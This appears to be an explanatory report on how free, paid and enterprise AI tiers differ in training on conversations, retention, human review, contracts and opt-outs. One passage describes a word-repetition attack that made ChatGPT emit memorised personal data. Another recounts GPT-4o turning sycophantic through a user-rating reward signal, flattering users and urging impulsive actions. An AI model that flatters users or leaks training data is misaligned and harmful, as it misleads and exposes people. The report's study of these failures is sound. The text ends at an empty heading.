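# Safety and privacy protections in free, paid and enterprise AI tiers

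## What are the tiers, and what can differ between them?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. Each relies on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The companies offer these assistants in tiers. A tier is a level of access with one set of terms, such as a free account, a personal subscription, a workspace for a small firm or a contract with a bank.

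The visible differences between tiers are how much a person can use the AI and which model answers. Tiers can also differ in whether the company trains later models on conversations, who may read them, how long the company keeps them, and whether advertisements appear beside them. They can also differ in their safeguards (the refusals, filters, age checks and access rules that limit harm from a model) and in how the company catches misuse.

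Tiers can be free or paid, and they can be consumer or business. Individuals hold consumer tiers under consumer terms, and organisations hold business tiers under commercial terms. The price of a tier does not determine which terms apply. Someone who pays OpenAI $500 a month for a personal plan is still on consumer terms, while an American pharmacist can use ChatGPT for Clinicians for free on commercial terms.

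### The ladder at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI is a convenient example because it has nearly every kind of tier. The prices below come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing*, a guide from a software vendor.

| Tier | Who holds it | US price per month | Main contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individual | $0 | Terms of Use |
| Go | Individual | $8 | Terms of Use |
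| Plus | Individual | $20 | Terms of Use |
| Pro | Individual | $100, $200 or $500 | Terms of Use |
| Business | Organisation, at least two users | $20 per user (paid yearly) or $25 | Services Agreement |
| Enterprise | Organisation | Negotiated | Services Agreement, sometimes with custom terms |
| API | Developer or organisation | By usage | Services Agreement |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Verified US clinician | $0 | Services Agreement |

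ChatGPT's free tier allows more use than it used to. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* that free users could send unlimited text messages by August 2026. In November, Medina (2026) found the same in *ChatGPT gratis* and noted that users reach the limits on tools first, with separate limits for file uploads, images, voice and in-depth research.

ChatGPT Go is unusual among the paid tiers because its subscribers may still see ads. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it would test ads on Free and Go in the United States, and promised to keep Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise ad-free. By August 2026 it was extending the ads to India, according to *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026). Free users can turn ads off without paying if they accept fewer features, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*.

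A Business seat on a yearly plan costs the same as Plus and moves the user from consumer to commercial terms. However, Business requires at least two seats, and Lindy describes a freelancer working alone who found that it had never been an option for her. Business also adds a shared workspace, an administrator and central billing, and offers Standard and Premium seats with different amounts of usage.

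Business tiers differ, partly because enterprise customers negotiate their terms. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists Enterprise extras that include control over encryption keys, a choice of ten regions for storing data and, for eligible customers, custom legal terms. OpenAI (2026) also gives Enterprise, education and health-care customers control over how long it keeps their data, but does not list ChatGPT Business among them.

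The API, or application programming interface, lets developers send requests to a model from their own software. A person may use it without knowing, through a shop's chatbot or a note-taking app. Their agreement is then with the developer, who holds the contract with OpenAI.

Several versions serve particular professions and sectors. ChatGPT Edu is for schools and universities, and ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospitals and similar organisations. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also cover a version for financial services. US government bodies can use versions of ChatGPT and the API named after FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services; both appear in OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*. A separate contract, OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), covers a product for teachers that OpenAI classes as neither a consumer service nor a business one.

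Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also separate consumers from organisations, but their tiers differ. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have free tiers (Caswell, 2026, *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?*). By 2025 Anthropic was selling Claude to individuals as Pro and Max, and to organisations as Team and Enterprise. It has also used the absence of advertisements as a selling point. In February 2026 it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertising in chatbots (Wigington Intelligence, *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*).

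Google and Microsoft already sold office software to many organisations, so the account a person signs in with often determines which terms apply to their AI tools. Gemini in a personal Google account comes under consumer terms, while Gemini in a Workspace account (Google's office suite) comes under the employer's or school's contract. In January 2025 Microsoft began offering Copilot Chat to people with work accounts at no extra charge and on commercial data terms. Google's API has had a free allowance with different data terms from the paid service, so even for developers the terms can depend on whether they pay.

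### Which document governs which tier

The same contract, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), covers the Free plan and the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans in the United States. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate version. OpenAI explains how it handles personal data in a privacy policy. Under the contract, that policy "does not form part of these Terms".

The OpenAI Services Agreement governs the business tiers. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the agreement covers the API, Enterprise, Business, Clinicians and other services for businesses and developers. It includes a data processing addendum, which is an annex on personal data.

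Which terms apply depends on the service and the account, so a person can move from one set of terms to another without intending to. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to move a personal ChatGPT account opened with a work email address into the employer's workspace, after notice, where the employer's administrator controls it. Conversely, under OpenAI's service terms, the employer's commercial terms don't cover an employee's use of OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, even if the employee signs in with a workspace account.

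It matters whether a promise is in a contract or on a policy page because a company can rewrite the page by itself. OpenAI revised its US privacy policy on 9 February 2026, the day it began testing advertisements, according to Wigington Intelligence, and again on 12 June, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's data processing addendum took effect on 1 January and is still dated December 2025. A regulator can pursue a company that breaks its published policy, but a user can sue for breach of contract only if the promise is in the contract.

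Consumer terms are a contract, but the provider can change them fairly easily. OpenAI gives thirty days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, and other changes take effect when it posts them. A user who disagrees must stop using the service. A dispute in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how this works in practice, although it concerned usage and not privacy. In September, OpenAI said it would halve the usage included in its $200 plan without lowering the price (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). On 30 October, after complaints, it instead doubled the limits on all its Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Subscribers could only create bad publicity or cancel, which was enough in this case.

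An organisation with a signed contract has more protection against changes to the terms. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, which it replaced in January 2026, OpenAI agreed that updates would not apply to order forms both parties had already signed, except for changes required by law and features launched later. This protection expressly excluded purchases through an automated ordering page, so a small firm that bought a few Business seats online was closer on this point to a consumer than to a bank with an Enterprise contract.

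The contracts also differ in how much a customer can recover from OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement classes a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential information and lets the customer seek compensation for indirect losses if OpenAI breaches confidentiality, within a general cap of twelve months' fees. The consumer terms have no confidentiality clause, exclude indirect losses, and cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of twelve months' payments or $100. A free user could therefore recover at most $100, except where local law allows more.

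### Controller and processor

European data protection law also distinguishes between data controllers and data processors, and other privacy laws have close equivalents. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and, in the wording of OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), in accordance with the controller's instructions.

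When a law firm uploads a client's letter to ChatGPT Enterprise for a summary, the firm is the controller because it chose the purpose, and OpenAI is its processor. If the client pastes the same letter into a personal account, no organisation is between the client and OpenAI. OpenAI then decides what else happens to the text, within the limits of its policy and the law, and is the controller for those uses.

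As a processor under the current addendum, OpenAI must tell the customer about a data breach without undue delay, give notice of new subcontractors so that the customer can object, submit to a limited audit once a year where the law requires it, and return or delete the data when the contract ends. Under European law, an individual has rights against a controller, including access and deletion, but no right to instruct it on how to process the data.

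The customer has somewhat less control than the word "instructions" suggests. The addendum defines the customer's instructions to include the agreement itself. OpenAI drafted that agreement, which allows it to use content to enforce its own policies, so a customer who signs is instructing OpenAI to check the customer's compliance.

### What happens to a prompt

Suppose someone pastes a letter from a hospital into an assistant and asks what it means. Five things can then happen to the text.

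1. **Answering.** The provider's servers receive the letter, combine it with hidden system instructions and any memories from earlier chats, and run the model. If the user has connected an outside app, parts of the conversation may also go to that app's owner, who has separate terms.
2. **Logging.** The provider stores the prompt and the response, partly so that the user can return to the chat and partly for its own operations. Under an arrangement called zero data retention it keeps neither after answering, apart from stated exceptions.
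3. **Misuse checks.** Classifiers, automated systems that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, examine the request or the response. Some checks run before the answer appears. Others look for patterns across many requests and so need a record of them.
4. **Human review.** Staff or contractors may read the conversation, because a classifier flagged it, because the user reported a problem, or because the company wants people to grade the quality of answers.
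5. **Training.** The provider may add the conversation to the material from which a later model learns, possibly months afterwards.

These are separate decisions, so a provider can stop one practice and continue the others. The promise "We do not train on your data" covers only training. A company could keep that promise and still store the hospital letter, scan it and have an employee read it.

Training aside, OpenAI's commercial contract lets the company use a customer's content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may also keep content that breaks its rules after the contract ends. These permissions help it detect criminal customers, which would be difficult if it could never look at business traffic. Still, a buyer who asks only about training misses the other four stages.

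### Why companies differentiate

Every answer uses computing power that the provider must pay for. API prices give a rough idea of how much, because developers pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. The model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs 4.5 cents, and twenty of those a day cost $27 a month, more than a Plus subscription. Serving a free user costs the provider less than this, because list prices include a margin and free users can get a cheaper model, but the total is still large with 1.2 billion weekly users.

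Cost explains usage limits, weaker models and advertising, which OpenAI justifies as a way to keep free and low-cost access available. It explains little of the difference in privacy, because leaving a conversation out of the training data adds almost nothing to the cost of responding, and storing a conversation for longer costs more than deleting it.

The value of the data explains more. Developers can learn from real conversations what people want and where the model fails, and paid testers would struggle to reproduce that variety. A company that sells advertising can also use the conversations to choose which ads to show. Providers will therefore give up these uses most readily for customers who would otherwise not buy.

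Organisations often cannot use an AI provider without a contract, because the law requires one. Under European law, an organisation that controls personal data must have a binding contract with any company that processes the data for it. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with a company that handles patient records for it. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) bars customers from putting such records into OpenAI's services without one. A provider that refused to sign would therefore lose the hospital as a customer. Someone asking about their own illness has no comparable legal duty, so they lack that bargaining power.

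Large buyers can also negotiate terms that the law does not require. The Services Agreement that OpenAI offers through a US government purchasing schedule includes a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service, but the standard online version of May 2025 does not. An earlier example relates more closely to privacy. In OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), the company promised to follow its enterprise privacy commitments when handling content, and it published those commitments on a web page. In government terms from 2024, the same page is attached to the contract, which presumably fixes the wording for that customer.

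ChatGPT for Clinicians helps show whether protections follow users' legal duties or their spending power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians* reported that OpenAI launched it on 22 April 2026, free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. These users pay no subscription and mostly sign up individually, yet eligible clinicians can sign a business associate agreement from the settings menu, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page. A $500-a-month Pro subscriber does not get those terms, though OpenAI may well hope that the clinicians' employers will become paying customers.

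## Whose conversations are used to train the models?

OpenAI and Anthropic may train new models on conversations from personal accounts, whether free or paid, unless the user opts out. They do not train on conversations from business tiers unless the customer agrees. The evidence on other large providers is older but mostly fits this pattern, though Google's API has been an exception.

### Defaults by tier

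In this table, "yes" means that the provider may train on a conversation if the user changes nothing.

| Tier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Free personal account | Yes (Free) | Yes (Free) |
| Personal subscription | Yes (Go, Plus, Pro) | Yes (Pro, Max) |
| Workspace for an organisation | No (Business, Enterprise) | No (Team, Enterprise) |
| Education | No (Edu) | No (Claude for Education) |
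| API | No | No |

OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists Free, Plus and Pro as the plans with data sharing on by default. It doesn't list Go, but Go belongs with them because OpenAI reserves the right, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, to train on content from its services for individuals generally. A Pro subscriber has the same default as a free user, and a firm with two Business seats has the same default as a bank.

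Free users and subscribers can both opt out of training by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and they keep their chat history if they do. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can turn it off too, but the browser stores that choice, so they have to repeat it on another device. Organisations can instead opt in. API customers, for example, can share data with OpenAI by giving feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out models.

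For the other large providers, the best comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers the policies of six American developers as of May 2025. It concludes that Google, Microsoft and Meta could all train on consumer chats by default, and it mentions no exemption for subscribers. *Indicator User Privacy* (2025), a table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports the same default in July 2025 for Google, Meta, xAI, which makes Grok, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It notes that Google exempted the enterprise version of its product.

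Secondary sources contradict one another partly because some are out of date. The institute's table, for example, lists Anthropic as not training on users' conversations by default, which was correct in July 2025 but wrong by October.

Another disagreement is over whether users of Google's Gemini app could opt out of training. King and colleagues write that Google offered no clear way to do so, but they list an opt-out in their table. In 2025 the same setting controlled both training and whether Gemini saved a user's history, so a careful reader could have counted it as an opt-out or not. It gave users a worse choice than ChatGPT did, because those who wanted to keep their conversations out of training also had to give up their history.

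Google's API is an exception to the general pattern because its default has depended on whether the developer pays. Under the 2025 terms for the Gemini API, Google could use prompts and responses from the unpaid allowance to improve its products, but promised not to do so with those from paid use. It applied the paid rule to developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK even when they used the unpaid allowance. Elsewhere, if a developer had not paid, Google could learn from the messages of the app's users, who had no obvious way of finding out.

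The distinction between free and paid accounts is easy to confuse with the one between consumer and enterprise accounts. King and colleagues describe a "two-tiered system" in which consumers have to opt out while "paying customers have it by default", but their evidence is about enterprise customers. Millions of people pay for ChatGPT Plus and still have to opt out. King and colleagues are more accurate in their recommendations, where they write that businesses have greater privacy protections than the public.

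### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from 19 February that year, allowed training on a user's conversations only if Anthropic's systems had flagged them for a safety review, the user had reported the material to Anthropic (through the feedback buttons, for example), or the user had explicitly opted in.

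On 28 August 2025, Anthropic asked all users of Claude Free, Pro and Max to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, including those run from these accounts in Claude Code, its programming tool (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). New users would choose during sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to respond. The deadline was originally 28 September, according to Anthropic's log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After the deadline, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

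The same choice determined how long Anthropic kept the conversations. It would keep them for five years if the user agreed and for the existing 30-day period if the user refused. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training.

Commercial customers kept their old terms. The exemption covered Claude for Work (the Team and Enterprise plans), the government and education versions, and the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Subscribers to Max, Anthropic's most expensive personal plan, were not exempt and got the pop-up.

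The design of the pop-up drew the most criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described a large black "Accept" button above a small switch for training, which Anthropic had turned on by default. A dark pattern is an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Existing users had to respond to the pop-up, but anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning off the switch agreed to training and to five years of storage.

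The Decoder also argued that the design was unlawful in Europe, where a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent. The strength of that argument depends on whether Anthropic needed consent. In the new policy, Anthropic claimed a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI benefits society, as Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, an entry in a public archive of companies' terms. Legitimate interest is a separate legal ground in European data protection law. It does not require consent, but it fails if users' rights outweigh the company's interest. A regulator could therefore object to the training even if it accepted the preset switch, or object only to how Anthropic had presented the choice.

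Anthropic has since revised the policy without reversing the change. In January 2026 it added a link to a policy on health data and rearranged its regional disclosures. The July 2026 revision covered connected apps, identity checks and research participation, and Anthropic repeated that users can control whether it trains on their conversations. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* noted that Anthropic's summary of the July revision did not mention the five-year period, which suggests that it still applied. ConductAtlas logged another edit on 12 September and listed its severity as unknown.

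Anthropic says on its help page *Is my data used for model training?* that it will use chats for training if "you choose to allow" it. In the policy clause that ConductAtlas copied in June 2026, Anthropic says it may use them "unless you opt out". For someone who clicked through the 2025 pop-up, the two mean the same thing, because leaving the switch alone counted as allowing it. The policy wording describes the default better, because users have to act to keep their chats out of training.

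### What the policies of six developers contain

King and colleagues at Stanford studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because they belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By one estimate, the six companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy, followed its links to more specific ones, and opened a chatbot account to collect any documents a new user would see. This gave them 28 documents, including six from OpenAI.

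They then labelled each passage of the documents by hand according to the practice it described. Many of the labels came from the principles of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives Californians rights to know what a company has collected about them, to correct and delete it, and to limit the use of sensitive information. The researchers added some elements of European law and new labels for practices that neither law names, such as training on chats. A second team member reviewed each person's labels. They did not use a language model for any of this because they did not trust one to be accurate.

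The researchers' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the other five, because its privacy policy did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company might review and retain users' interactions to improve its AI models. Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified".

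In their abstract, King and colleagues report that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training. One of the four, Google, trained on data from users aged 13 to 18 only if those users opted in. The researchers inferred that the other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, "likely" trained on teenagers' chats because they allowed teenagers to have accounts and described no separate treatment for them. This inference is reasonable for Meta and OpenAI but weaker for Amazon, because the paper's text and table disagree about whether Amazon allowed teenagers to have accounts.

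Microsoft collected data from under-18s but excluded signed-in minors' data from training. Anthropic barred under-18s but did not check ages at sign-up. OpenAI has since allowed parents and guardians with a linked teenager's account to manage whether the company can train on the teenager's conversations.

King and colleagues argue that a conversation can reveal more sensitive information than a form. In their example, a database entry would record that someone is HIV-positive, but a chat may also include how the person caught the virus. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files and tried to blur faces in images. Anthropic and OpenAI put more emphasis on teaching their models not to reveal personal information. Anthropic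 now also says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Neither gives figures for how much gets through.

A study of policies can show what companies permit themselves to do, but not what they actually do. A company that says it "may" train on chats could be using nearly all of them or a small sample. King and colleagues could not tell how many conversations were used in training, how well any filter worked or how many users had opted out. They also had to interpret what the policies left out, so a company that filtered carefully without saying so would look the same in their tables as one that did not filter.

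Their results also go out of date quickly, since most describe a single month. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that new products and regulators' actions were the main reasons for edits to privacy policies. It also found the policies long, vague and hard to read without a college education. This supports the Stanford team's complaint that a user would struggle to find the rules, but it also means that some of the team's codes are based on wording with no definite meaning.

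Even so, the direction of the main finding is hard to dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic publicly state their consumer defaults, and these match how the researchers classified them. King and colleagues argue that the defaults matter a great deal because most people never change a default, particularly one whose effects they cannot see. They also object to OpenAI's label for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing seem slightly selfish, and the same screen does not mention any risk to the person who agrees.

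### What opting out does not reach

Opting out stops the ordinary use of a person's future conversations. Several other uses can continue.

Feedback is the exception to a training opt-out that users can most easily trigger by accident. If someone who has opted out rates a single ChatGPT response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including any medical details shared earlier. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation when a user rates a response, for up to five years, and may train on it after detaching it from the user's ID.

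Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company may also use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its internal safety models, whatever the user's setting. Users do not control what the classifiers flag, and classifiers make mistakes. Someone describing abuse they have suffered may use much the same words as someone planning it. Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's ID before training, but according to PPC Land it can reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

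OpenAI has a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. During sessions in one programme, Daybreak, it may train on content from a personal account even when the user has turned training off. OpenAI says the data help it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. A security researcher with a personal account therefore has less control over whether their content is used for training during their most sensitive work than during the rest of it.

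Opting out also cannot undo training. Anthropic will leave a user's data in models it has already trained and training runs it has already begun, but promises to keep previously stored chats out of later runs. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out. Deleting old chats can help. According to OpenAI's page on consumer data, the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

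ChatGPT's voice mode has a data-sharing control separate from the main training setting. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also has a separate setting for sharing additional context from a user's programming environment. Turning off training in ChatGPT does not change the Codex setting. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation does not affect whether it can be used for training.

For a single sensitive question, a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude is more dependable. Neither company uses these chats to improve its models, even if the user has left the main setting on. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and if the user saves it, the rules for ordinary chats apply.

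None of these controls lets people protect their information when it appears in someone else's conversation. If a man pastes his sister's messages into Claude and asks how to reply, his setting determines whether her words can be used for training, even if she has opted out on her own account or has never used a chatbot. Business tiers can give such people more protection, as when a law firm uploads a client's letter under its own, more protective terms.

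### How training can expose personal data

A model can memorise part of its training data and reproduce it for a stranger. This privacy risk is separate from the risk that an employee reads a chat or a hacker steals it.

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training adjusts its internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. For most text, the model can improve its predictions by learning general patterns. A phone number follows no general pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it in some form. Someone who later types the words that came before the number may then receive it.

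Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that models do not store text like a database and cannot go back to their training data. That is a fair description of how models handle most text, but they could still memorise some of it. Anthropic also says on the same page that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training set, which would be pointless if Claude could never do so.

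Researchers have extracted memorised training text from commercial systems. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After many repetitions, it began producing passages from its training data, some of which contained real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a helpful assistant, and it did not reproduce such passages in ordinary use. The experiment therefore showed that the absence of memorised text in normal conversations is weak evidence that a model has not memorised any.

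In 2025 Cooper and colleagues reported memorisation on a much larger scale, finding that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. The danger to an ordinary chat is probably lower than this suggests, because a private conversation normally appears in the training data only once. A famous book appears many times, in copies and quotations, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely.

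Chats are riskier than their rarity suggests. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that training sets of this size will contain personal data unless developers work to keep it out. According to *Stanford HAI’s New Privacy Paper Argues Foundation Models Create a Different Class*, a summary of the brief by the vendor Captain Compliance, models may be more likely to memorise unusual data, and material from the later stages of training is especially sensitive. An account of a rare illness in a small town would be unusual data. Developers may well use conversations in the later stages, when they turn a general text predictor into an assistant.

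Filtering personal information out of chats before training protects users better than training a model not to reveal it, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. But filters work best on information with a recognisable form, such as an email address. King and colleagues point out that a chat's context can identify someone even after a company has removed the name, and that models are good at inferring personal details from scattered clues. The chance that a particular sentence from a typical user will resurface is probably small, but nobody outside the companies can estimate it well, because the companies do not publish what proportion of chats they use, at which stage of training they use them, or how often they test for leaks of users' conversations.

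### Do real conversations make better models?

The companies say they need the data, and their reasons are plausible. OpenAI argues that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' specific problems. Anthropic expects such training to improve coding, analysis and reasoning. Microsoft, as quoted by King and colleagues, argues that a greater variety of conversations helps its models with regional languages and cultural references.

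Anthropic said that training on users' chats would make its systems better at detecting harmful content and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Before the 2025 change, it could already train its safety models on flagged conversations. Adding ordinary chats helps because flagged conversations exclude the harmful ones that an earlier classifier missed and include few of the harmless ones that a classifier should leave alone.

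This is a good reason to collect some ordinary conversations, but it doesn't settle what the default should be. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic asked for permission before training on consumers' chats, and King and colleagues still counted it among the frontier developers. A company could therefore build leading models without training on everyone's chats by default, although Anthropic evidently concluded that more chats would help. The companies also manage without default access to business conversations, which would presumably be just as useful for improving a model at office work. Business customers still benefit from the models improved with consumers' data.

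More user data can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May the company acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

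One cause was a reward signal that OpenAI added for this update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A reward signal is the rule developers use to score a model's responses when they refine it, adjusting the model to earn higher scores. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

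OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. The trial had much the same weakness as the ratings because it also relied on what users appeared to like.

The episode weakens the simple argument that sharing more data makes the model better for everyone. The benefit depends on what the company does with the data, which a user deciding whether to leave the setting on can't check. But the episode doesn't refute the providers' case. OpenAI said the ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it blamed a combination of changes rather than the ratings alone. Learning which answers people like is also different from learning what they ask about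 or where a model makes mistakes.

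## Who can read a conversation, and how long is it kept?

A provider can keep a conversation even if the user opts out of training, and its employees or contractors may be able to read it while a copy exists. On a business tier, the user's employer may be able to read it too.

### How long providers keep conversations

The ChatGPT periods in this table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its 2025 guide for workspace administrators, *Data governance and compliance*. The ordinary API period comes from ConductAtlas. The last two rows come from Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

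| Conversation | Tier | How long the provider may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | ChatGPT personal accounts and Business | Until the user deletes it |
| Saved chat | ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes it or it reaches the workspace's own limit |
| Deleted chat | ChatGPT | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions |
| Temporary chat | ChatGPT | Up to 30 days |
| Request and response | OpenAI API | 30 days, with exceptions |
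| Request and response | OpenAI API with zero data retention (ZDR) | Not kept after answering, with exceptions |
| Chat that a reviewer has read | Consumer assistants | Up to three years after the user deletes it |
| Chat flagged for safety | One consumer assistant | Up to two years, and up to seven for the classifier's scores |

Paying makes little difference to how long chats are ordinarily kept. By default, ChatGPT Business and Enterprise store saved chats for as long as the free tier does. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more. OpenAI warns that a short limit leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to refer to.

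Deleting a ChatGPT chat removes it from the account immediately, and nobody can restore it, but OpenAI can keep it beyond 30 days if it has been de-identified or is needed for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. Deleting the chat also doesn't delete files that ChatGPT has saved to the account's file library, such as a hospital letter uploaded as a PDF.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats can still draw on existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised version before starting. If the user opens a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to an outside service, that service may keep the data for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

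The longest retention periods apply to conversations that a person has reviewed or a classifier has flagged. Christakis mentions the three-year period while discussing Google's Gemini, but does not name the provider with the two- and seven-year periods. The seven-year period covers only the classifier's scores, so the conversation itself should be deleted long before then. A score reveals much less than the text, but if the provider can still link it to an account, it shows that the person once wrote something that looked dangerous.

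Anthropic keeps Claude chats for up to five years if the user allows training, but deleting a conversation overrides this period. Anthropic also plans to keep data for 30 days from all customers of its most capable models, including those used to zero data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### Who may read a conversation at the provider

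OpenAI says its staff or contractors may read conversations from consumer accounts for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a problem, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it, logs each access and trains the people involved. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want someone to review.

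People can also read some business customers' conversations. A guide from Usercentrics, a privacy software vendor, describes OpenAI's rules, though it still uses the name ChatGPT Team for what is now ChatGPT Business. According to the guide, OpenAI's employees could read stored Team and API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and contractors bound to confidentiality could sometimes do so too. Employees could read Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover a conversation with the customer's explicit permission, or where the law required it.

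The main difference is therefore why people read conversations. OpenAI has people read consumer conversations to improve its models, but does this with a business customer's conversations only if the customer agrees to share data. In 2026, a leak gave outsiders a view of how the consumer review works.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors rated and criticised ChatGPT's responses, partly to make it less sycophantic and stop it presenting itself as human. They could see whole conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

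OpenAI hid usernames from the contractors and tried to remove personal information before they saw a conversation. However, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, and that this summary sometimes indicated what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. It also reports that OpenAI relied on a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI itself warns that this model can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

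A filter of this kind should catch most email addresses and phone numbers. It is less likely to catch a sentence such as "I'm the only midwife on the island", which contains no name but identifies one person to anyone who knows the island. A memory summary could reveal which island it is.

The leak is strong evidence that the reviews took place on a large scale and that personal details reached the reviewers. Cox reports that OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. The leak is much weaker evidence of how often they did, because a few revealing prompts could appear whether the filter nearly always works or often fails.

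OpenAI's rules indicate that conversations from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts were eligible for review unless the user had opted out of training, so a subscriber paying $200 a month had no more protection than a free user. If someone who had opted out then rated a response, that whole conversation could be used for training and, presumably, seen by the reviewers. Business, Enterprise and API conversations were excluded unless the organisation had opted in to sharing, which an administrator can do for a whole workspace.

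Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, the company said that this covers users who have switched the setting on and that it removes account identifiers before the review. Those users include anyone who accepted Anthropic's 2025 pop-up without changing the preset switch.

Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has people review chats with its assistant. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, August 2025) describes a report that contractors reviewing these chats repeatedly saw personal data, including phone numbers and email addresses. Two of them said they had seen selfies. According to King and colleagues, the reporters behind the report identified at least one person from chat data that contractors had shared with them.

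### Whether users are told

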